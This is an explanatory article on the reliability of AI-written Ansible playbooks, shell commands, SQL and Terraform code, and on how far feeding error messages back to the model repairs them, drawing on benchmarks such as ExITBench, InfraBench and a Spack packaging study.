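# How reliable are AI-written Ansible playbooks, shell commands and SQL queries, and how far can error messages repair them?

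## What playbooks, shell commands and queries are, and how a repair loop works

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write instructions for running systems. These are usually written in specialised languages, and the main kinds are Ansible playbooks for tasks such as configuring servers, Bash commands for tasks such as finding files, and SQL queries for tasks such as fetching records. The programs are often only a few lines long, but they act on real machines and data, and models often get them wrong. A common remedy is to send the error message back to the model and ask for a new version. How much this repairs depends on the language and the kind of mistake.

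### The languages

Ansible is an open-source tool for configuring many computers at once. It runs on one machine, the controller, which connects to the others over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, as Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, explain. Its programs, called playbooks, are text files in YAML, a format that shows structure by indentation. A playbook contains one or more plays. Each play names a group of machines and lists tasks for them, and each task calls a module, a ready-made function with arguments. This task installs the Apache web server on a Debian machine:

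```yaml
- name: Install Apache
  ansible.builtin.apt:
    name: apache2
    state: present
```

The first line is a label for human readers. The second selects the module for apt, Debian's package manager. The last gives the wanted state, but no line gives the steps for reaching it. According to Ansible's documentation, most modules check whether the machine is already in the wanted state and, if so, exit without doing anything. This comparison of wanted and actual state is called state reconciliation, and a task that changes nothing on its second run is idempotent. Portland State University's course page *Ansible* contrasts this approach with logging in and editing files by hand, which works exactly once and leaves nothing for a colleague to review.

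Terraform applies the same idea to cloud services. Its files declare which servers, networks and databases should exist at a provider such as Amazon, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes resources until they match the files. Both kinds of file are called infrastructure as code.

Bash is the usual command language of Linux. A command consists of a program's name followed by options, or flags, and arguments:

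```bash
find /workspace -type f -amin +60
```

*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a `find` command as its example of a correct translation. The request was for the files in one directory that were last accessed more than an hour ago. `-type f` limits the search to ordinary files, and `-amin +60` limits it to those last accessed more than 60 minutes ago. Bash runs each line as written, without comparing the system to a desired state, so `mkdir reports` creates a directory the first time and fails the second time because the directory already exists.

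SQL is the language of relational databases, which hold data in tables with named columns:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Oslo';
```

The query describes the rows wanted and leaves how to find them to the database. It works only if the database has a table `customers` with columns `name` and `city`. The schema lists these names and the type of each. Cloud providers also have schemas, which list the settings that each resource accepts.

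### Where an error can show

A program can fail at four points between the model's output and the result the user wanted, and where it fails largely determines what kind of message, if any, comes back.

The first step is parsing, which checks the text only against the grammar of the language. The parser in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, applies fixed syntactic rules and doesn't look up table or column names, according to the PostgreSQL manual (a copy is in Crunchy Data's *The Parser Stage*). For example, `SELECT email FORM customers;` fails at this step. PostgreSQL reports a syntax error at `customers`, one word after the typo, because `FORM` could be a new label for the column.

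After parsing, a program can be grammatical and still refer to things that do not exist. Static checks, which run before the code does, compare names and types with a known list. PostgreSQL does this in a separate step after parsing. Take this query:

```sql
SELECT c.customer_id, o.total
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id;
```

For a query that looks in `customers` for `customer_id`, a column that belongs to `orders`, Bytebase, a vendor of database tools, shows a message that the column `c.customer_id` does not exist, with the hint "Perhaps you meant to reference the column "o.customer_id"". Ansible offers `ansible-playbook --syntax-check` and a separate rule checker, ansible-lint. Bash checks almost nothing before it runs a script. A misspelt `fnid` is valid syntax, so the error appears only when the shell reaches that line.

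A static checker cannot catch some errors because they depend on the target machine. Councilman and colleagues describe playbooks that install the Python package numpy across a whole system. On Red Hat's Linux, several package names work, including `numpy`. On Debian, the apt package has to be `python3-numpy`. A task that asks apt for `numpy` parses and calls a real module with valid arguments, but fails when it runs. By then, earlier tasks in the playbook have already taken effect, which is harmless in a test environment but can cause problems on a live server. Ansible's check mode, `--check`, reports the changes a playbook would make without making them.

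The last point of failure is the comparison with what the user wanted, which no program makes unless somebody has written a test. With `-60` instead of `+60`, the `find` command lists the files accessed within the past hour, the opposite of the request. This is a silent error, because Bash runs the command and its exit status (the number that shows whether a finished command succeeded or failed) indicates success. Councilman and colleagues found a more damaging silent error in playbooks meant to set an environment variable permanently. The module searches a file for a matching line and replaces it. Some of the generated code searched for the variable's name without the equals sign after it, so a search for `key` could also match the line that sets `keys` and overwrite it.

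### The repair loop

The loop needs a request in plain language, a model, a checker or a place to run the code, and a limit on the number of rounds. Context such as a database schema is optional. It then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a program from the request.
2. The checker parses or validates the program, or the system runs it.
3. If no error comes back, the loop stops and returns the program.
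4. If an error comes back and rounds remain, the loop builds a new prompt from the failed program and the error text, usually with the original request, and the model writes a replacement. The loop returns to step 2.
5. If no rounds remain, the loop stops with the last program, which still fails.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorLLM*, write the central step for SQL as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

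$$y_{k+1} = M\big(q,\; S,\; y_k,\; \mathrm{Exec}(y_k, D)\big)$$

Here *q* is the user's question, *S* the schema, *y<sub>k</sub>* the query after *k* rounds, *D* the database, and *M* the model. Exec(*y<sub>k</sub>*, *D*) is what the database returns when it runs the query, either rows or an error.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, built a very simple repair loop. They gave 699 C programming tasks to 16 models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, and checked the programs with the gcc compiler. From the second round on, the prompt contained the failed program, the compiler's message and a request to fix the code. The loop ended when the program compiled or after five rounds. Five is a common limit. For example, AgentCoder, a system described in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), stops when all its automatically generated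 tests pass or after five iterations. Later rounds usually repair less than early ones, as Dai and Liu (2025) also observed in *FeedbackEval*.

Repair loops differ mostly in what the model is given. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) describes an early form of the loop in which the model explains its own code in words before the next attempt. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes IaCGen, a system for cloud templates that keeps the whole conversation from round to round, whereas earlier systems treated each round in isolation.

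In all these variations, the loop stops when the output passes the checker. The user's request is used in step 1 and perhaps in the later prompts, but it affects the decision to stop only to the extent that the checker tests for it.

### Why an error message helps

The simplest reason is that an error message shows where the fault is. Kjellberg and colleagues classified the errors that remained on the tasks where the loop had helped most. Compared with single attempts, calls to undefined functions and missing main functions together fell by 86.8%, and syntax errors fell by 75.5%. For both, the compiler's message identifies the line or function at fault. Programs in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 43.6%, and answers that mixed explanation and code without marking where the code began fell by 35.7%. A C compiler that is given Python or English prose lists syntax errors that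 are accurate but help little with the repair.

A message can also supply a fact about the environment that the model lacked. A model that has never seen the schema can only guess which table holds the customer ID column, and the hint about `o.customer_id` identifies it. Other messages give less information. When apt finds no package called `numpy`, the error shows that the name is wrong, but the model still has to come up with the right one.

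A retry is also another attempt, so it is hard to tell how much of a loop's success comes from such facts. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tried to separate the two, using three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases, each pairing a model with a Python task it had already failed eight times. Some retries saw only the failed code, some also saw facts from its execution, and some saw the code with generic bullet points of the same shape, as a placebo. Others started afresh and saw none of this. Retries with facts solved a net 15 more cases than those with the placebo and 18 more than those with the failed code alone. But retries with facts and fresh attempts both solved 26 cases, and the advantage over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample.

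So execution facts probably provide some information, while showing a small model its own bad code does harm. I am cautious about extending the tie to databases and servers, though, because the prompt for a Python exercise contains most of what the model needs, whereas fresh attempts can only guess a column name that isn't in the prompt.

The third benefit is a check from outside the model, such as a parser's result, which does not change with the wording of the prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and correct their own answers with no outside information. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy instead rose to 89.7%. Much of the gain came from leaving right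 answers alone. Those models are long obsolete, but Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in SQL, where models asked to correct a query that is already correct tend to change it and break it.

All of this holds only under two conditions. The error must produce a message, and the message must point near the cause.

The first condition often fails. In a pilot experiment by Hong and colleagues, only 3% of incorrect SQL queries raised an execution error. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary software. They gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 200 real bugs to fix, both with unrestricted test runs and with none. Running code raised the share of bugs fixed by 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Of the failed fixes, 81 to 100% had passed the checks the agents chose to run, so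 the agents had no error to react to.

On the second condition, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that artificially improving the feedback made repair significantly more effective. The kind of error also matters. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) tested models on students' faulty programs and found them better at repairing syntax and type errors than logical errors, which a compiler does not report.

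### How studies measure success

The pass rate is the share of programs that a checker accepts. Functional correctness means the code does what the request asked for. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of its output. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for cloud infrastructure code, also runs unit tests, while *GenSIaC* (2025) uses GPT-4 to score the code. Functional correctness figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

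Suppose a user asks for the newest version of Apache on a Red Hat server, where the package is called `httpd`, and the model writes:

```yaml
ansible.builtin.yum:
  name: httpd
  state: present
```

The module exists, the arguments are valid, and ansible-lint accepts `present`. But on a server with a two-year-old Apache, Ansible finds the package installed, changes nothing and reports success, so the program passes without upgrading Apache. The correct last line is `state: latest`, which Ansible's page on the apt module also recommends for upgrading a particular package. However, ansible-lint rejects `latest` in package installs, and its documentation recommends replacing it with `present`. A repair loop that uses this linter as its checker could therefore turn a correct program into a wrong one.

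The compiler study found the same gap. The loop raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Kjellberg and colleagues then checked the 16 models' answers to three tasks by hand, 48 answers in all. Outright failures fell from 26 to 14, but correct answers rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the repaired programs ran but did only part of the job. For cloud code, *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) notes that IaCGen's feedback raised the share of templates that deploy, while agreement with the user's intent stayed far lower.

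Many studies also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is functionally correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating *n* programs for a task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counting the number *c* that pass the tests:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* programs drawn from the *n* are all wrong, and the final score is the average over all tasks. If 2 of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. More attempts can raise the score a lot. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

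That second figure is useful only if someone can pick out the correct program from the hundred. The researchers had unit tests for this, but a person who wants one shell command generally has none. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also points out that the formula assumes independent attempts. The rounds of a repair loop are not independent, since each starts from the previous failure, so success within five rounds is not the same measure as pass@5. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* therefore uses a separate name, PassItr@n, for success within *n* rounds of feedback.

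## Ansible playbooks: what 17 models got wrong on 126 tasks

In *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on ExITBench, a benchmark of 126 Ansible tasks that checks each playbook by running it and inspecting the result. The best model solved 18.8% of the tasks with a single attempt. The researchers also sorted the failures by cause and let five models try to correct failing playbooks.

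Hassan and colleagues posted a first version in May 2025 under the name ITAB. It covered 14 open models, whose weights anyone can download. The final version adds three commercial models and the self-correction study.

### How the benchmark tests a playbook

The tasks come from Stack Overflow, the programming question-and-answer site. Hassan and colleagues started with 52,727 posts about IT automation from 2012 to 2022. They filtered out problems that needed unusual modules or that they couldn't reproduce in a Linux container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate machine). They then reviewed a sample of 200 by hand and dropped those that were too vague or depended on outside services. The remaining 126 fall into seven categories. Server configuration is the largest, with 27 tasks. The others are file management, variable management, policy configuration (such as firewalls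 and access rules), networking, deployment pipelines and templating, in which Ansible fills in text from a pattern written in a small language called Jinja2.

The model receives the original post, a description of four test machines (Ubuntu, Alpine, CentOS and Red Hat Linux) and a constraint, such as the file where the result must appear. If the playbook passes a syntax check, it runs in fresh Docker containers. Python scripts then run 733 tests across the 126 tasks, checking file contents, service status, configuration values and so on. A playbook counts as correct only if it runs without errors, passes its tests and is idempotent.

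For example, one deployment task is to write a playbook that checks every machine for a certain file and records in a second file whether "the service" exists. The test runs the playbook with the first file missing and checks for a negative answer, then creates the file, reruns the playbook and checks for a positive one. A playbook that always wrote the same sentence would run without errors both times but fail the test.

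Some tasks barely touch the system. One networking task only asks for two variables and a line that prints them. But the prompts ask for more than the person on Stack Overflow did, because they require a production-ready playbook that works on all four kinds of Linux. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best open model, sometimes answered the most detailed prompts with needlessly complicated playbooks, and some failed because of the additions.

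### The scores

Each model wrote 22,680 playbooks: 15 for every combination of task, three levels of detail in the prompt and four settings of the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output. These are the averages for the three commercial models, the three best open models and the weakest one, in percent:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.8 | 22.2 |
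| GPT-4.1-Mini | 14.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier. The open ones had 3 to 15 billion parameters, which was small even then, and the researchers didn't test the larger commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

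Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 18.8% of the tasks in one attempt and 22.2% within ten. If it had an 18.8% chance on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 88% within ten. So it gets a small group of tasks right nearly every time and the rest wrong nearly every time. Asking again is close to useless for the tasks it usually gets wrong, so any gain from a repair loop would have to come from the feedback.

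Low temperatures gave the best results for single attempts, but higher ones helped a little across ten attempts, because the attempts differed more. On a task that required Ansible's check mode, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used it correctly only at the highest temperature, and then only twice. Higher temperatures also led to new mistakes, and on a task that had to run on one particular machine, the number of kinds of error rose from four to eight.

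### Nine kinds of error

To find out why playbooks failed, Hassan and colleagues took one representative task from each of the seven categories, sampled 15 failed playbooks per model and sorted them by hand, 1,517 failures in all. They arrived at nine types:

| Error type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 19.3% | YAML that does not parse, or one task that calls two modules |
| Attribute and parameter | 17.6% | A setting that the file-finding module does not accept |
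| Variable | 12.3% | A loop that uses a variable the playbook never defines |
| Path | 10.5% | `/tmp/server*` where the task needs each server's own directory |
| Host | 10.4% | A playbook for one machine that runs on another |
| Template | 9.0% | A Jinja2 block that opens and never closes |
| Module | 8.6% | Windows modules such as `win_copy` on Linux machines |
| Logic and compliance | 6.8% | Setting up a web server although the prompt ruled it out |
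| Output format | 5.6% | A result printed in a different format from the one the task prescribes |

The examples match the error types only approximately, because Hassan and colleagues assign few of theirs to a type and the boundaries between types are unclear. For instance, they classify a comparison between a string and a number as an attribute error in one list and as a comparison error in another.

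The shares also leave out two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, because 82% and 100% of those models' failures were syntax errors. That leaves 1,351 of the 1,517 failures. These come from seven tasks, and most models contributed a similar number regardless of how often each one failed. Councilman and colleagues also found a wide range of errors in generated Ansible code, including wrong package names and loose search patterns, but did not count them.

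Hassan and colleagues combine six of the error types into two large groups. Variable, host, path and template errors make up 42.1% of the failures, which they attribute to poor reasoning about state reconciliation. That name is a little broad, because Ansible's modules do the reconciling and aren't at fault here. The models lose track of which machine a task runs on, which file an earlier task created, and which value a variable holds by the time a template uses it. In one task that loops over nested data, 20 of 30 low-temperature playbooks from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed on undefined loop variables. The model often reused the variable names from the Stack Overflow post instead of the ones the benchmark had set.

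The other group, knowledge of modules, accounts for 26.2% of the failures and consists of attribute and parameter errors and module errors. Typically the model picks a suitable module but configures it wrongly, though sometimes it picks the wrong module. On the deployment task with the two files, nearly all models used Windows modules at least some of the time, although the prompt described four Linux machines. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised these modules from training data with a lot of Windows code.

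Mistakes in this group should, in principle, be easier for a repair loop to fix. When a task passes an unsupported parameter, Ansible's error message usually lists the supported ones, which is the information the model lacked. But a playbook that runs on the wrong machine may produce no error message.

Weak and strong models failed in different ways, which the overall percentages don't show. Syntax errors made up 45.2% of CodeLlama-13B's failures but only 2.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Of Claude's failures, 34.1% were attribute and parameter errors, 23.9% were output format errors, 19.6% were logic and compliance errors, and about 20% were of the four types in the state group. The state group, which Hassan and colleagues emphasise, is therefore mainly a weakness of the smaller models in their sample. Repair loops may miss output format errors and logic and compliance errors, which together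 made up more than 40% of Claude's failures, because a playbook that prints its result in the wrong format or does something the user ruled out can finish without any error.

### When the message points to the wrong task

Some errors do produce a message, but far from the cause. Hassan and colleagues give an example in which a playbook picks the right updates for the version of CentOS that a machine runs. This is a shortened version with different names:

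```yaml
- name: Choose updates for version 7
  ansible.builtin.set_fact:
    updates: el7
  when: ansible_distribution_major_version == 7

- name: Choose updates for version 8
  ansible.builtin.set_fact:
    updates: el8
  when: ansible_distribution_major_version == 8

- name: Show the choice
  ansible.builtin.debug:
    msg: "Updates: {{ updates }}"
```

The module `set_fact` stores a value in a variable, and `when` gives the condition under which a task runs. On a machine with CentOS 8, the following happens:

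1. Before the first task, Ansible collects facts about the machine. It stores the major version as the string `'8'`, not as the number 8.
2. The first task compares `'8'` with the number 7. They differ, so Ansible skips the task, as it should.
3. The second task compares `'8'` with the number 8. A string never equals a number in Ansible's expressions, so this condition is false too. The comparison is perfectly legal and raises no error. Ansible skips the task and reports the skip in the same way as the first one.
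4. The third task needs the variable `updates`. Neither of the earlier tasks has set it, so the playbook stops with the message that `updates` is undefined.

The message therefore points to the third task, which is correct. The mistake is in the second, where the condition should read `== '8'`. The log shows that Ansible skipped the version 8 task on a machine running version 8, but someone has to know the machine's version to notice that the skip is odd. A syntax check doesn't help, since both the correct and the faulty playbook pass it.

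An easy but wrong repair is to have the third task use a default value when `updates` is undefined. The playbook then runs to the end and shows the wrong updates without an error message. The original mistake would also have produced no error message if no later task had used the variable.

This type mismatch was the most common error for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the task that had to run on one particular machine. It occurred 15 times at a temperature of 0.2 and 15 times at 0.8. Over the same range, invalid YAML fell from 13 cases to 9 and wrong host names rose from 3 to 7. The model seems to have learned the wrong type for this value, and more randomness does not change that.

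### Warnings in the prompt

Hassan and colleagues tested whether better prompts could prevent the common errors in nine of the open models. The new prompts included instructions to define all variables before using them, avoid invalid paths, choose modules that suit the machine, use only valid attributes and follow the prescribed output format.

The paper reports gains of 1 to 4 percentage points from the new prompts, which is a fair summary for the models that improved. On pass@10, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 12.0% to 15.5%, and CodeLlama-13B gained the most, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Four of the nine models got slightly worse. The warnings in the new prompts may not explain all of the gains, because the prompts also dropped the demand for comprehensive error handling, which may have made the tasks simpler.

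The version example suggests why the warnings help so little. A reminder to define variables gives a model no reason to change `== 8`. To correct it, the model would need the information that Ansible stores the version as a string.

*Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, by Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), examines prompts that contain the facts themselves. The researchers asked 16 models, mostly from 2025, for Ansible roles (reusable packages of tasks and files) that install the web server Tomcat. With a short request, 10 of the 16 wrote code without syntax errors, but every role had security weaknesses, such as passwords in plain text. The researchers then wrote long prompts for Tomcat and the database MongoDB that listed each security requirement with its exact value, such as the owner and permissions of the log directory.

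Only 4 of the 16 models produced usable code from the long prompts. Konala and colleagues deployed this code and audited the running systems against the Center for Internet Security's security benchmarks. Claude Opus 4's code met 95.2% of the requirements for Tomcat and all of those for MongoDB. The best roles on Ansible Galaxy, the public library for such code, met 23.8% for Tomcat and 42.9% for MongoDB, though their writers weren't working from the list of requirements.

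Precise facts can help a lot, but only if the model can follow a long list of them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote clean code for the short request but incomplete code with syntax errors for the long one. Each model wrote only one role per product, so some of these results may be due to chance.

Hassan and colleagues conclude that prompts alone won't solve the problem and suggest further training on Ansible. SLMFix, a small repair model, uses that approach.

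### Correcting a playbook after it fails

The self-correction study used a playbook similar to the version example. It detects the operating system version and crashes on some machines because the variable `install_patch_name` is undefined. Hassan and colleagues chose it because models often failed on it. In each round, the model received the failing code, the full Ansible log and the test results, including a line that showed whether the playbook had printed the correct version.

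GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite found the cause and fixed the playbook in one attempt. Three open models still failed after five or more rounds. Two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fixed the crash but not the logical error, so the tests kept failing. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 cycled through attempts without meaningful progress.

The feedback here was much richer than in most repair loops because it contained the results of tests written for this task. A loop that stops once the playbook runs without an error would have returned the playbooks from Qwen and Llama as repaired.

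This is a very small study, with one task and five models. It leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at first attempts. It also doesn't compare repairs with fresh attempts, as İşcan did for Python, so GPT-4.1-Mini might have solved the task on a second try without any feedback. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact dividing line between the commercial and open models, but superficial repairs are what one would expect when the error message names the wrong task.

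An older experiment shows that more informative feedback can lead to more helpful repairs of Ansible scripts. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring LLM-based Automated Repairing of Ansible Script in Edge-Cloud Infrastructures*, collected 58 faulty scripts from open-source projects, along with the bug reports and the corrections the developers had accepted. They asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for repairs, and three doctoral students judged whether the answers would help. From the faulty script alone, ChatGPT running GPT-4 gave 4 helpful answers. It gave 20 with the title of the bug report and 28 with the full report. The reports described the symptoms, the location of the fault and the direction of the fix. An error message rarely covers all of this, and in the version example it gives only the symptom.

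### Newer models

No one seems to have published ExITBench results for models from 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform. Some newer benchmarks test similar work.

In *MicroRemed*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) had nine models write Ansible playbooks to repair running systems made up of many small cooperating services. The researchers deliberately caused faults, such as an overloaded processor, a slow network or a wrong configuration setting, and gave the model a report naming the affected service and the type of failure. After the playbook ran, the benchmark checked whether that fault was gone.

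With one attempt, the best model, Qwen3-Plus, repaired 30.3% of the faults. In a second setup, the model could inspect the running system before it wrote the playbook and had one retry if the repair failed. Qwen3-Plus rose to 38.9%, and the nine models gained about 7 points on average, although DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped from 21.7% to 20.4%. The models almost never repaired a crashed service or a configuration error in one attempt, but they repaired some of both in the second setup. Because that setup added the inspection and the retry together, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from feedback on the failed playbook.

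MicroRemed gives the model a diagnosis. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether models can make the diagnosis themselves, using 59 recorded incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The model has to find the root causes in the logs and other records, and it gets no credit if it misses one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 47%. Longer investigations didn't give better answers, partly because some models added side effects and earlier events to their list of causes. The version example requires the same skill of working back from a symptom to the task that caused it, though ITBench-AA doesn't involve writing any configuration.

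*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents from 2026. It tested 18 combinations of an agent program and a model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a database or setting up a storage cluster. In one task, settings had drifted on machines managed by Puppet, an older configuration tool that, like Ansible, works towards a wanted state. The agents had full control of the machines, usually for 30 minutes, and didn't have to write a playbook. They could run a command, read the output and try something else, so each attempt was in effect a repair loop with many rounds.

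Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, completing 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%) and averaging 89.2% with partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the same agent program, completed 36.1% perfectly. These numbers aren't comparable with ExITBench's, because the tasks are different and the agents could see the results of their own commands. Still, it's very likely that the strongest models with live feedback can now do better than ExITBench's best score of 18.8%.

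Most of the remaining failures cause no error. Gao and colleagues divided their checks into three groups. Across all agents, 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked passed, as did 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last (for example, after a restart), but only 38.9% of those on cleaning up. The cleanup checks all come from two tasks, so that last figure may not hold more widely. On the Puppet task, agents passed 44% of the cleanup checks, and they often failed to remove packaging leftovers or correct scheduler limits that had drifted from their proper values.

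The other task came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity didn't match the central registry. Strong agents restored the flow of data but left a marker in place that showed the incident as still open, and only 1 of 54 checks that it had been cleared passed. This may be partly because the agents couldn't see the grading rules. But although they got plenty of feedback from the machines, none of it would have told them they had forgotten the marker.

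## Terraform: why each round of feedback fixes less than the last

Terraform gives a repair loop more feedback than Ansible does, because it checks a configuration in stages, starting with the provider's schema, before it changes anything. Loops on Terraform and similar languages fix many errors in the first few rounds but make little progress after that. Many of the programs that pass still don't do what the user asked for.

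### Validate, plan and apply

A Terraform file consists mostly of blocks like this one, which declares a storage bucket at Amazon Web Services (AWS):

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "logs" {
  bucket = "logs"
}
```

The first label gives the resource type, the second is a name for use elsewhere in the file, and `bucket` sets the name Amazon will use.

`terraform validate` compares the file with the provider's schema. It checks syntax, attribute names and value types without contacting any remote service, according to *terraform validate command*, a reference page from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp. If a model writes `name = "logs"` instead of `bucket = "logs"`, validate reports the line and the unsupported argument.

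`terraform plan` repeats these checks, then compares the configuration with the resources that already exist to work out what it would create, change or delete. It needs a value for every variable and usually access to the cloud account, so it also catches a variable without a value or a lookup for a machine image that doesn't exist.

The provider's own rules only come into play when `terraform apply` makes the changes. Bucket names normally have to be unique across all of Amazon's customers, and `logs` is already taken. Validate accepts the block above and plan shows one new bucket, but apply fails with the error `BucketAlreadyExists`. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a script that sets up a service in the Japan region, where the provider doesn't offer it.

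The later stages catch more errors but are more expensive to run. Validate takes seconds, whereas apply needs a real account and creates resources that cost money and may be insecure while they exist. Most studies therefore stop at validate or plan, but IaCGen, the system that keeps the whole conversation from round to round, deploys its templates. *AI is writing more of your Terraform*, an article by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reports that only 20.8 to 30.2% of six models' first attempts deployed on DPIaC-Eval, the benchmark from the IaCGen paper.

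### Ten rounds with a linter

*Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation* (Palavalli and Santolucito, 2024) is an early study of the loop for cloud code. It used CloudFormation, Amazon's own language for declaring cloud resources and a close relative of Terraform. The checker, cfn-lint, compares a template with Amazon's schemas and some best-practice rules, so its feedback resembles that of `terraform validate`.

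GPT-4o wrote five templates for each of 33 descriptions from Amazon's collection of example templates, 165 in all. After every version, the model received the template and cfn-lint's messages and had to correct the errors, for ten rounds. The researchers repeated the whole process six times. The total number of errors and warnings fell quickly at first, then by less each time, and hardly changed from about the fifth round, with slight rises in the eighth and ninth.

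The total number of errors stopped falling because some repairs created new errors, occasionally several for each old one. Some of the messages were also hard to use. In one example, cfn-lint reports that the expression `{'Fn::GetAZs': ''}` is not a string and places the error at line 1, character 4575, because the whole template is on one line. The expression returns a list of Amazon's data-centre zones where the template needs a single zone. The usual fix is to select one item from the list, but the message doesn't include it.

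The study counts errors rather than templates, so it doesn't show how many templates ended up error-free. It also doesn't measure whether the templates met the request. Palavalli and Santolucito point out that an empty file would always satisfy the schema.

### Thirty attempts at a Spack recipe

GPT-4o might have stalled because it was too weak, or because ten rounds were too few. *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (Melone, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger model over more rounds. In the study, models wrote recipes for Spack, a package manager for supercomputers. A recipe is a short Python class that lists a program's versions, dependencies and build options. As in Terraform, the model has to get the names right, along with how the parts depend on each other. But the test is closer to `terraform apply` than to `terraform validate`, because Spack resolves the dependencies and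 then builds and installs the software.

With one attempt and no help, 19.7% of GPT-5's recipes installed. When the model also had a condensed description of the software's build files, an existing recipe for a similar package, and the errors from each failed attempt, success reached 74% by the fifth attempt and about 83% by the fifteenth. Another 15 attempts added almost nothing. For two packages, the model alternated between two errors, and fixing either one brought back the other.

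Better information helped more than extra rounds. With two similar recipes as references instead of one, GPT-5 reached 82.9% within five attempts, so a second example helped about as much as ten more rounds. Clearer messages also helped a weaker model, since build logs can be long and obscure. Adding `spack audit`, a static check that lists problems such as missing fields and undefined dependencies, raised GPT-4.1's success after five attempts from 38.9% to 60%.

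Some of the remaining failures have causes other than the model. Only about 76% of the human-written recipes for these packages installed in the same environment, partly because some of the software no longer builds. GPT-5's plateau may therefore be close to the highest score possible there.

Repair loops for ordinary code also level off, often sooner. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Every model made its largest gain, between 2.4 and 9.8 percentage points, in the first repair round, and most of the total gain came within two rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) compared several repair tools and models and found that most of the achievable gain came in the first three to four steps.

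### A simple model of the plateau

A small calculation shows how such a curve can arise. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a model gets a share *s* of programs right on the first try. The checker can see a share *v* of the failures, and the rest are silent errors. In each round, the model fixes each remaining visible failure with probability *q*. After *n* rounds, the share of correct programs is:

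$$s + (1-s)\,v\,\big(1-(1-q)^n\big)$$

The term (1−*q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that a visible failure survives all *n* rounds. With *s* = 0.3, *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.5, the results are:

| Rounds of repair | Correct programs | Gain from this round | Programs the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | | 65.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 17.5 points | 82.5% |
| 2 | 56.3% | 8.8 points | 91.3% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 4.4 points | 95.6% |
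| Limit | 65.0% | | 100% |

Each round gains half as much as the one before because only half as many visible failures are left to fix. The share of correct programs can't go above 65%, since the other 35% contain silent errors that never trigger a repair. The pass rate still climbs towards 100%, so anyone who watches only that will think the loop works almost perfectly.

A better model or clearer messages would raise *q*. With *q* = 0.9, the first round reaches 61.5% instead of 47.5%, but the limit stays at 65%. The limit rises only if the checker detects more errors, for example by running `apply` instead of `validate`. With *v* = 0.8, the limit is 86%.

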